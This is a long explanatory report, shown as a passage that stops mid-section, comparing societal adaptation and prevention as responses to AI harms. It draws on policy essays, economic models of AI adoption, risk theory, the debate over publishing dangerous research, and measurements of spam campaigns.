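# Letting society adapt to AI harms or preventing them

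## What it means to adapt to a harm and what it means to prevent it

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing parts of society, such as laws, courts, banks, newsrooms, mail software and everyday habits, so that AI does less harm. It doesn't change what AI systems can do or who has them. Prevention means stopping or delaying a harmful capability by limiting what developers build, release or allow to spread. Governments and AI companies practise some of both, and people disagree about how much society can rely on adaptation. Those who would rely on it heavily often point to earlier technologies that frightened people at first and later became tolerable.

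Photo editing is one such case. In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, Newsweek warned that governments with something to hide would soon have no reason to worry about photographers. Jeffrey Westling, a policy associate at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recalled that warning in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* in January 2019. Deepfakes, realistic AI-generated video or audio of things that never happened, had just begun to alarm American legislators. He argued that the country had been through this before and that the predicted crisis of truth had never arrived.

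Westling argued that people had learned from bad fakes. In June 1994 Time ran a heavily darkened version of O.J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover, while Newsweek, on the same supermarket shelves, ran the unedited picture. The outcry, and later rows over retouched fashion models, taught many people what editing software could do, and readers began to judge a picture by who had published it. Westling wrote that no major law was necessary because "society adapted on its own", and that crude deepfakes from phone apps would educate viewers in the same way. Westling granted that anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake and that far more people now share news online than in the 1990s, but still advised legislators to hold off.

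Even if that is a fair account of photographs, "society adapted" leaves out who adapted, when, and who bore the burden. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the same approach would work for an AI-written fraud or an AI-run break-in.

### Where each kind of measure acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm from AI into five stages. In development, somebody creates a capability. In diffusion, the capability becomes available to users. In use, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm. Initial harm is the first harmful event that results, which in a crime is the success of the plan's first step. Impact is the damage that follows, in lost lives, lost money or weakened national security.

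Society can step in just before any of these stages, which gives five kinds of intervention. Limits on development and on diffusion are prevention, because they change what AI can do or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three avoidance, defence and remedy. These make up adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a chosen person under a false identity to get passwords or documents. A criminal might, for instance, use a new general-purpose model to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff.

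| Stage | What happens in the attack | What could stop or soften it | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | The company trains the model to refuse such requests, or decides against building it | Development (prevention) |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | The company releases it gradually, or only through its own servers, where it can cut off customers who break the rules | Diffusion (prevention) |
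| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | The manufacturer keeps names and contact details out of reach; the state makes punishment a credible threat | Avoidance (adaptation) |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal reaches secret files | Staff training, software that flags suspect mail, and a rule that few people can open the files, and only with a colleague's approval | Defence (adaptation) |
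| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | The manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones; the government gives engineers reasons not to go and work for the buyer | Remedy (adaptation) |

A mail filter counts as adaptation here, even though in everyday speech it "prevents" fraud, because the model that wrote the message remains as capable and as easy to get as before. Punishment counts as avoidance, although courts impose it after the crime, because it protects people by deterring criminals who expect it. A measure that acts late in the chain may still need early preparation. The planted documents, for example, count as remedy, but the manufacturer has to plant them before anyone breaks in.

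The same chain applies to an ordinary financial scam. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the paper's authors, suggests visible law enforcement for avoidance, better spam filters and public awareness for defence, and insurance or compensation for remedy. Remedy is easy to imagine for a scam because the loss is money, but it can do much less for people killed by a copied weapon.

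The distinction between adapting to a harm and preventing it is sometimes unclear. When Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, the defences they list include making AI systems act as people wish, which changes the systems themselves. They also recommend staged release, which limits diffusion, because it gives society more time to adapt.

Bernardi and colleagues compare preventing and adapting to AI harms with climate policy. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions deals with the risk at its source, as prevention does, while flood defences and different crops reduce the damage from whatever warming still happens. Governments pay for both, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is a useful reminder that a society doesn't have to choose one or the other, but it makes adaptation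 look easier than it is, because fraudsters rewrite their messages to get past a new filter, whereas the sea doesn't change tactics when a wall is built. Bernardi and colleagues also note that AI's part in a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the part emissions play in warming, so it is harder to see what needs adapting to.

### Waiting, early exposure and paying in advance

Someone who says that society should be left to adapt may have any of three policies in mind.

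The form of adaptation that takes the least effort is to do nothing and wait. Westling's essay on Techdirt comes close to this position, at least for government. He ends it confident that society will find ways to reduce new harms without legislation. Under a policy of waiting, society learns from harm that the earliest victims have already suffered. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation arises unplanned, but they think it usually benefits from deliberate effort. They point out that pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because walkers took more care.

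A second policy is to expose people to a harm early, so that they learn before much is at stake. BuzzFeed did this on a small scale with a public service announcement that showed a fake Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. Phib proposed something broader in *Desensitizing Deepfakes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. Phib asked whether a flood of harmless, silly deepfakes could teach people to doubt a convincing fake video of a president announcing a nuclear attack. The idea was modeled on a popular series of clips in which US presidents appear to play computer games together.

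Phib saw a risk that the plan, by showing what deepfakes can do, might also advertise them to manipulators. One commenter worried that people who met fakes everywhere would come to think the world even crazier than it is, and preferred something openly educational. Phib's strongest doubt, raised later in the discussion, was that the worst deepfake may be one that feeds into an immediate decision, before anyone has time to analyse it. Months of practice on campaign videos might not help much there. The post offered no data either way, and Phib said the idea could use more rigorous study.

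AI companies use a larger version of the argument to defend releasing their products step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it prefers a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI generally smarter than humans. It argues that successive releases give people, policymakers and institutions time to see what the systems do, adjust the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also wrote that it would change course significantly if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits.

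Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) spelled out what the argument assumes. If AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones, it says, developers can practice for that moment only by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2, a text generator it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of such caution. If progress is continuous, developers and the public learn from each system about the next, and releasing systems helps safety. The argument therefore depends on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones, and OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

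Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the contrast between caution and gradual release. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) reports his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so the release was both cautious and gradual. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also connects GPT-2 to gradual release. In his view, the fears about the model looked overblown in hindsight, but the episode gave rise to the strategy.

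Unlike a comic video, gradual release gives people the capability as well as teaching them about it, so a fraudster can learn from ChatGPT too. OpenAI also earns money from the releases it defends, so its claims about their benefits deserve the same scrutiny as any seller's.

The remaining policy is to pay for defences in advance. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba, 2026) makes this case for the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to OpenAI. Fire burned cities until people created hydrant networks, fire departments and building codes. Electric light came to Manhattan in 1882, and electrocutions and public panic followed. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code then made electricity safe enough for a child to flip a switch. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe," Zaremba concludes. When the essay appeared, the Foundation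 was finalising more than $130 million in grants for such work, and it expects to put $25 billion into resilience and the life sciences together in the coming years. Most of this spending is still planned. Zaremba also concedes that making fire safe took millennia and electricity decades, while there are only a few years to do the same for AI.

Zaremba and others call the aim resilience, which is a society's capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it. For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience depends on whether a society can keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, working out possible responses, putting some of them into practice and measuring whether they work. Waiting skips the early steps of that cycle. Exposure may help with those steps by showing which risks are real, but somebody still has to design the response and pay for it.

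### Who does the adapting

In the popular version of the Photoshop argument, the danger receded mostly because people saw bad fakes and grew wary. This is adaptation through public distrust, in which ordinary people become less willing to believe or act on a certain kind of image, message or call. Institutional defence is adaptation that organisations carry out on people's behalf, such as mail filters, checks on who sent a message, bank controls, newsroom rules and police work.

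Much of the evidence in Westling's essay is about institutional defence. News outlets wrote policies on which pictures they would print. The Los Angeles Times fired a journalist in 2003 for altering photographs from Iraq. Reddit banned the community that had given deepfakes their name, along with all involuntary pornography, and Facebook announced heavy spending on detection. None of these steps required a new law, so they are consistent with the claim that society managed without major regulation. But each required an organisation with the power to sack, ban or spend, which a sceptical public lacks.

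The two kinds of adaptation also work together, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Westling says that readers learned to rely on the trustworthiness of the source. Readers who do this trust an editor instead of judging the picture themselves, and the habit protects them only while editors check their pictures and punish fakery. Without newsrooms, the same wary readers would have only a general doubt about photographs. As the 1990 Newsweek warning suggested, that doubt can help the guilty, who can dismiss a real picture when everyone knows that pictures can be faked. Scholars call this benefit the liar's dividend. How much each kind of adaptation reduced the harm from doctored photographs is a separate historical question with its own evidence.

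Computer security is a clearer case, because the public could do little to help. When worms began to spread through networks and cause billions of dollars in damage, the defence came from better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, prompt repairs and bounties for people who reported flaws. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe this history in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They acknowledge that for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline, and they think government help with security could plausibly have reduced the harm in those years.

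The right policy depends largely on which kind of adaptation limited the harm. If public distrust was enough, exposing people to fakes is a sensible and very cheap programme. If organisations did most to limit the harm, exposing people to fakes without organisational defences may leave them anxious and hardly safer, and the money should go to filters, bank controls and investigators. OpenAI's policy agenda includes both approaches. Under the heading of resilience, OpenAI (2026) lists AI literacy for the public and content provenance, the technical means of showing where a file came from.

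### Open-weight models and the case for a mixture

Prevention is vulnerable at the diffusion stage because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change. Bernardi and colleagues credit these models with increasing innovation, reducing concentration of power and making outside scrutiny easier. But people have also used them to make sexual images of others without consent, and images of child abuse. A small team with the weights can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. After such a release, society can respond to that model's harms only through avoidance, defence and remedy.

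Models with restricted access can also leak. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and it appeared online a week later. Training also gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues infer that a rule against any fixed level of capability would have to cover ever smaller actors, someday perhaps private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They add that prevention often hinders beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to both terrorists and medical students.

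They conclude that adaptation should complement prevention, and most people who argue for adaptation say something similar. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner opposes long-term nonproliferation, which means trying to keep a dangerous capability out of most hands for as long as possible. But she favours short, targeted delays to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to her own view. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against sweeping powers to block models, but accept that testing before release could help defenders if done well, and regard export controls on chips as a modest step.

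OpenAI, the best-known advocate of gradual release, has moved towards a mixture of adaptation and prevention. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls for evaluation before release, help for defenders before offensive hacking abilities become widely available, and measures to pace the most advanced development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Even so, OpenAI now says publicly that release and adjustment are not enough in every case.

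Advocates of adaptation still disagree about which risks call for adaptation and which for prevention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, proposes resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Toner limits her argument for adaptation to misuse. She writes that people have long experience with new tools reaching bad actors but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work with such machines.

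## Theory: when it is safe to learn from harm

Whether a society can safely learn from a harm depends on how bad the harm can get and on what is left afterwards. The usual starting point is expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the size of the loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways for a person to reduce expected loss. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a good lock does with burglary, and self-insurance makes the loss smaller when it comes, as a sprinkler does with fire.

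Prevention of AI harm roughly corresponds to self-protection, and adaptation to self-insurance. The match is loose because some adaptations, such as mail filters, also make fraud less likely to succeed. The match is closer if the event is defined as a dangerous capability reaching people who would misuse it. Prevention then lowers the chance of that event, and adaptation lowers the resulting damage.

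The choice between preventing harm and recovering from it depends heavily on the kind of loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a town suffers 1,000 frauds a year at $500 each. For $200,000 a year, it can keep most people from getting the tools fraudsters use, which halves the number of frauds. Or it can spend $50,000 a year on a bank scheme that freezes and returns 80% of the stolen money. Suppose the town also faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone and destroys everything, a loss given a notional value of $1 billion. Prevention again costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance. A recovery scheme again costs $50,000 a year, but it would be useless after this disaster because nobody would be left to compensate.

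| What the town does | Yearly cost of fraud | Yearly cost of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Prevention | $450,000 | $700,000 |
| Adaptation | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |

Each figure is the cost of the measure plus the expected loss that remains. Adaptation is by far the cheaper way to deal with the fraud, but it is a waste of money against the disaster.

The yearly totals understate the difference. The town can budget for fraud because about the same amount goes missing every year, and the bank learns something from each case that helps with the next. The disaster costs nothing until the year it comes. Over a century, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 becomes a chance of about 9.5%, or 4.9% with prevention. The century would most likely pass without a disaster, and nobody would find out that the recovery scheme was useless. The $1 billion figure is also somewhat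 artificial. Cook and Graham pointed out in 1977 that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can price properly, and that economists had no similar theory for irreplaceable ones.

Adaptation can still help against some large dangers. If a shelter or a vaccine let half the town survive a disaster that would otherwise have ended it, the loss would still be terrible, but people could rebuild. But somebody would have to provide that protection beforehand, without having seen the disaster.

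### Two models of learning

Expected-loss calculations assume that the odds are known. Nobody knows the odds for a new technology at the start, so a society also has to decide how to learn them. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations for how to do so.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

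In this model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, at a speed that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched to the technology. If people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that such a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

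A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain now is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector can't go back, times everything the sector would lose from then on. As the technology improves and the fear of disaster fades, switching becomes worthwhile in one sector after another, with the most dangerous sectors last. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

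Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the old technology improves by 2% a year, damage runs from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't go back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

It can make sense for a better technology to spread more slowly, because faster growth raises the present value of a lasting loss. Economists calculate that value by dividing the yearly loss by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With the example's discount rate of 4%, each dollar of yearly damage counts as about $71 in total if growth is 2.6%, and $500 if growth is 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but delaying them for a few years loses little of their total value. When the possible damage is small relative to output, faster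 growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

The dates deserve some scepticism. In the example the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so part of the wait is just for it to become useful. The formula with these numbers gives no adoption for about the first 18 years at the lower growth rate and about nine at the higher. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about all the values that matter.

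They also find that private firms would adopt the technology too fast, because a firm bears only part of the damage it may cause. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

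Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may learn nothing by waiting. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the harm can't be discovered then without some adoption. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because it works as if researchers could discover the harm without anyone using the product.

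Suppose that universal use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage of 3 in each. The chance that it is harmful is 45%, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. In the first period alone, adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.45 × 3, or −0.35. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful before the second period begins. If it is harmless, society keeps using it, which adds 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5, to the expected value. If it is harmful, society drops it and loses nothing more. The total is about +0.15, so adoption is worthwhile for what it reveals, even though the expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit.

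If society can't drop the technology, the result is reversed. Harmful AI then causes a net loss of 2 in the second period as well, which lowers the total by another 0.81, to about −0.67. At these odds society should not adopt the technology at all. But if the chance of harm is 35%, the same reasoning favours a trial in roughly half of the economy, even though that half could never give it up.

Gans compares each case with a society that cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI given the current odds, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

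| Where knowledge of harm comes from | Society can go back | Society can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Adopt sooner | Optimists hold back; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| Waiting, or tests in a lab | No change | Optimists hold back; pessimists don't change |

In both models, therefore, an optimist has reasons to be cautious when adoption cannot be reversed. The models differ because early use produces knowledge in Gans's but not in Acemoglu and Lensman's.

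The better assumption depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans accepts that testing in advance works for medicines and building codes, where the test resembles real use, but thinks it works badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, AI that can write essays may discourage students at first and give them personal tuition later, and a short trial might detect only the discouragement. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning through early adoption to future work, along with the possibility that early adoption raises the risk.

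Gans offers less support for releasing AI and seeing what happens than his conclusion about speed suggests. In his model, somebody watches for harm, recognises it and can cut back. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article, Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. Neither model includes a criminal who keeps using the technology after everyone else has stopped. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a society harmed by the misuse of one is in the right-hand column of the table, even if it has learned from the harm.

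Gans also considers spending on defences, such as cybersecurity and trusted sources of information. Defences reduce the harm from early use, but they also make what society learns from it less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. When society can go back, better defences therefore weaken the argument for adopting quickly in order to learn.

### Wildavsky's trial and error and Bostrom's reply

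The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a much broader case for learning from harm in *Searching for Safety* (1988), long before these models. He compared anticipation, which means trying to stop errors before they happen, usually through central regulation, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better and that regulators too often demanded "trial without error".

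His main reason is that anticipation requires knowledge people seldom have. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia-style essay, that regulators would have to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight because it relies on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisations that work, which people can apply to problems they never expected. Money spent guarding against the wrong danger also can't be used to deal with the one that occurs.

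Wildavsky also proposed a rule he called the rule of sacrifice, under which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. When a company fails, for example, others learn from it. If the state rescues every failing company, the economy gets worse at coping with change.

In his review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) agreed that some initial risks are necessary for long-term safety, but objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffers the harms. People whose lives may be damaged by others' errors are unlikely to find comfort in a vague benefit to everyone. Short also doubted that trial and error deserved so much credit for rising safety. Scientific study and public health monitoring had uncovered many hazards that people already lived with, and governments did some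 of that work in advance.

The rule of sacrifice holds only if the parts fail separately. Wildavsky made this point about backup systems, which spread risk as long as the failure of one part doesn't bring down its replacement. Short thought this condition critical because accidents in large, closely connected systems can spread in unexpected ways. If a thousand companies rely on one AI model, a serious flaw in it may reach all of them before any has time to learn from another's mistake.

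Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. He would anticipate a danger when people could predict it well and knew what to do about it, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described in *The Prophylactic Presidency* a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

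In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes endurable risks, which the people affected can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, meaning that it would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become.

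Bostrom argues that people learned to manage dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error. These were terrible, but humanity survived each of them. With an existential risk, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," so the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable, and people have to act beforehand. He gives the first atomic bomb test as an early example. Some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but nobody could responsibly have set off the bomb to find out.

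Bostrom's argument answers Wildavsky's general preference for resilience, but not his main point, that people are bad at foresight. Bostrom asks for foresight about disasters that have never happened, so a government that takes his advice may spend heavily on preventing the wrong one. Still, a society can't rely on resilience against a disaster that would leave no survivors. Because it can't learn from such a disaster afterward, theory, laboratory tests and smaller accidents of a similar kind become more valuable as ways to learn.

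Bostrom's distinction also applies on a smaller scale. A road death is terminal for the person who dies but endurable for the country, which can build a pedestrian crossing afterwards.

### When publishing a danger helps defenders

Both attackers and defenders can learn from a harm. This was part of the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, in which several researchers argued that publishing such models in full would make people safer, because defenders could study them and criminals would soon build their own anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced this reasoning to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and later tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe asked which conditions make that practice safe, and whether AI meets them.

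Publishing research helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have got the knowledge anyway. A foreign intelligence service may not need the research, and a petty criminal may not understand it. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it. Publishing ready-made code also helps attackers with less skill, and publishing a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

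Publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it and enough people are then willing and able to look for a solution. An effective solution must also exist and reach everyone who needs it without too much expense or effort. This is easier when one company can change a website than when millions of people each have to act.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace the locks by hand all over the world. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium favors attackers even more, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build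 a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often closer to the locks than to the software. AI can do things that normally require a person, so people who misuse it can exploit the ordinary ways people deal with one another. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's tendency to treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. That habit is useful and deeply rooted, and no one can remove it with an update.

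Automatic detection offers limited help. A system that recognised cloned voices might have to listen in on calls, use a lot of computing power and interrupt some genuine conversations. Attackers can also train their tools to get past a detector. In experiments with Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, the articles that got through a detector's filter were harder to catch. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who become warier of false information may start to distrust true information too.

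Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publication makes people less safe in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from a small number of examples and don't measure how often each condition holds. They also leave out the other benefits of open research, which may outweigh a loss of security. They accept that technical, institutional or behavioural solutions will exist in many cases.

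The chief executive's voice is arguably one of those cases. The company could require staff to confirm every large payment by calling back on a number they already have. This would change one procedure at one organisation, and everyone could go on trusting familiar voices. Harm that exploits a social habit is much harder to prevent when millions of people must change their minds than when an organisation can add a check before money is sent.

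### The time that defenders have

Even a good defence fails if it arrives after the attack. Toner calls the time defenders have the adaptation buffer, and its length depends on how the cost of AI changes. Although training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once some model has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop gaming chip only a couple of years later.

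A policy can target either the frontier, meaning whatever the most advanced models can currently do, or a fixed capability. Few organisations can afford to build frontier models, so a government has some hope of keeping track of them. Misuse usually depends on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year however expensive it was at first. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

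An inequality states when defences will be ready before a capability spreads. It is this report's own notation, not Toner's:

**W + D > T**

W is the warning time, from when defenders have good reason to expect a capability until a leading model first has it. D is the delay from then until the capability is widely available. T is the time defenders need to design, pay for and install their protection. Better forecasts, which Toner also calls for, increase W, and the short delays she favours increase D. Faster work on defences reduces T.

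Suppose tests show that a company's next model, due in six months, will be able to break into the control systems of water utilities. A year after that model appears, anyone can download one that does the same. The utilities therefore have 18 months to prepare. If they need 30 months to replace their old equipment, they will be exposed for a year. Better testing might add three months of warning, and an agreement to hold back open-weight models might add six months of delay. The utilities would then have 27 months, which is still too few. If the government also pays for extra engineers and this cuts the work to 24 months, the utilities will finish three months before anyone can download such a model.

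A margin like that is easy to lose. If somebody steals the company's model on the day it is finished, D falls to zero and the utilities have only the nine months of warning. Toner mentions that the margin could also be lost if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Utilities also don't all finish on the same day, and attackers can look for the late ones. The calculation also assumes that the company keeps criminals from misusing the model on its own servers in the meantime.

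Researchers can estimate D by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For W, developers can sometimes learn about a danger before it harms anyone, much as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. For example, AI companies run uplift trials, which test how much a model would help people make a biological weapon. Toner judged in 2025 that the evidence already supported a clear forecast for models that help novices create known pathogens. She thought the buffer for that capability had begun, and that work on defences should have begun too.

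She doesn't promise that there will be enough time. She writes that she doesn't particularly like our chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval. Defenders would then have to meet several deadlines with the same engineers and money. Where no effective defence exists, no realistic amount of warning or delay satisfies the inequality, so continued prevention is the only option.

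T also depends on who has to change. A mail provider can update a filter for all its customers at once, and a company can introduce a call-back rule within days, but water utilities have to replace equipment site by site. Nobody can say when the public will have changed a habit such as trusting a familiar voice.

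## Spam and doctored photographs: what reduced the harm

Spam and doctored photographs are probably the best examples of harms that society adapted to. Some observers thought spam would drive people away from email, and others expected digital editing to end photography's value as evidence. People still use email and trust many photographs. Anyone hoping to repeat that success with AI needs to know what improved. Wrongdoers may have made fewer attempts, fewer attempts may have reached anyone, or fewer people may have lost money. The harm may also look small only because somebody spends a lot of money containing it.

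### What happens to a spam message

Spammers have kept trying. Kaspersky (2026), which sells email security, classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. This figure doesn't show how many of those messages reached an inbox.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reported the first large measurement of what happens to spam between sender and buyer. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A few master servers issued Storm's orders, some infected computers relayed them, and thousands of others sent the mail. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as relays. They changed the links in the orders passing through these machines to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error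 when they tried to check out. Without the researchers, Storm would have sent the same spam with links to the real shop.

The table shows what happened to the pharmacy messages over 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | All |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
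| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

About three quarters of the messages got no further than the recipient's mail server. Some addresses were invalid, and many servers refused mail from computers on blacklists of known spam senders. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such blacklist at some point. Half of those added after they began sending were listed within an hour and a half.

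Filters then sorted the mail that servers had accepted. The researchers couldn't measure this step for every recipient, so they had Storm send spam to test accounts. Of every 100,000 messages, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, about two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department let through about 130. These results cover one campaign over a short period, and Kanich and colleagues warned against using them to rank the services.

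Still, they make it possible to guess who the visitors were. If every mail service had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and people would have had to click on nearly half of them to produce 10,522 visits. It is much more likely that most visitors used services with weak filters, and Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains with no apparent protection. The amount of spam people saw in 2008 therefore depended heavily on which service handled their mail.

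Good spam filters existed before all email users benefited from them. In Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007), a telephone survey of American adults, 37% of email users said that spam in their personal inboxes had increased, up from 24% three years earlier. In the test accounts, the share of spam that got through at well-run services had fallen, but spammers were still sending over 120 billion messages a day, according to one industry estimate at the time.

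### Where defenders can interrupt the business

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed more than 100 purchases from shops that spam advertised, to learn which part of the business spammers would find hardest to replace. One purchase began with an email advertising Viagra, which a botnet called Grum sent on 27 October 2010. The email linked to a Russian domain name, which a server in China matched to a shop running on a machine in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, and the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan. The tablets arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

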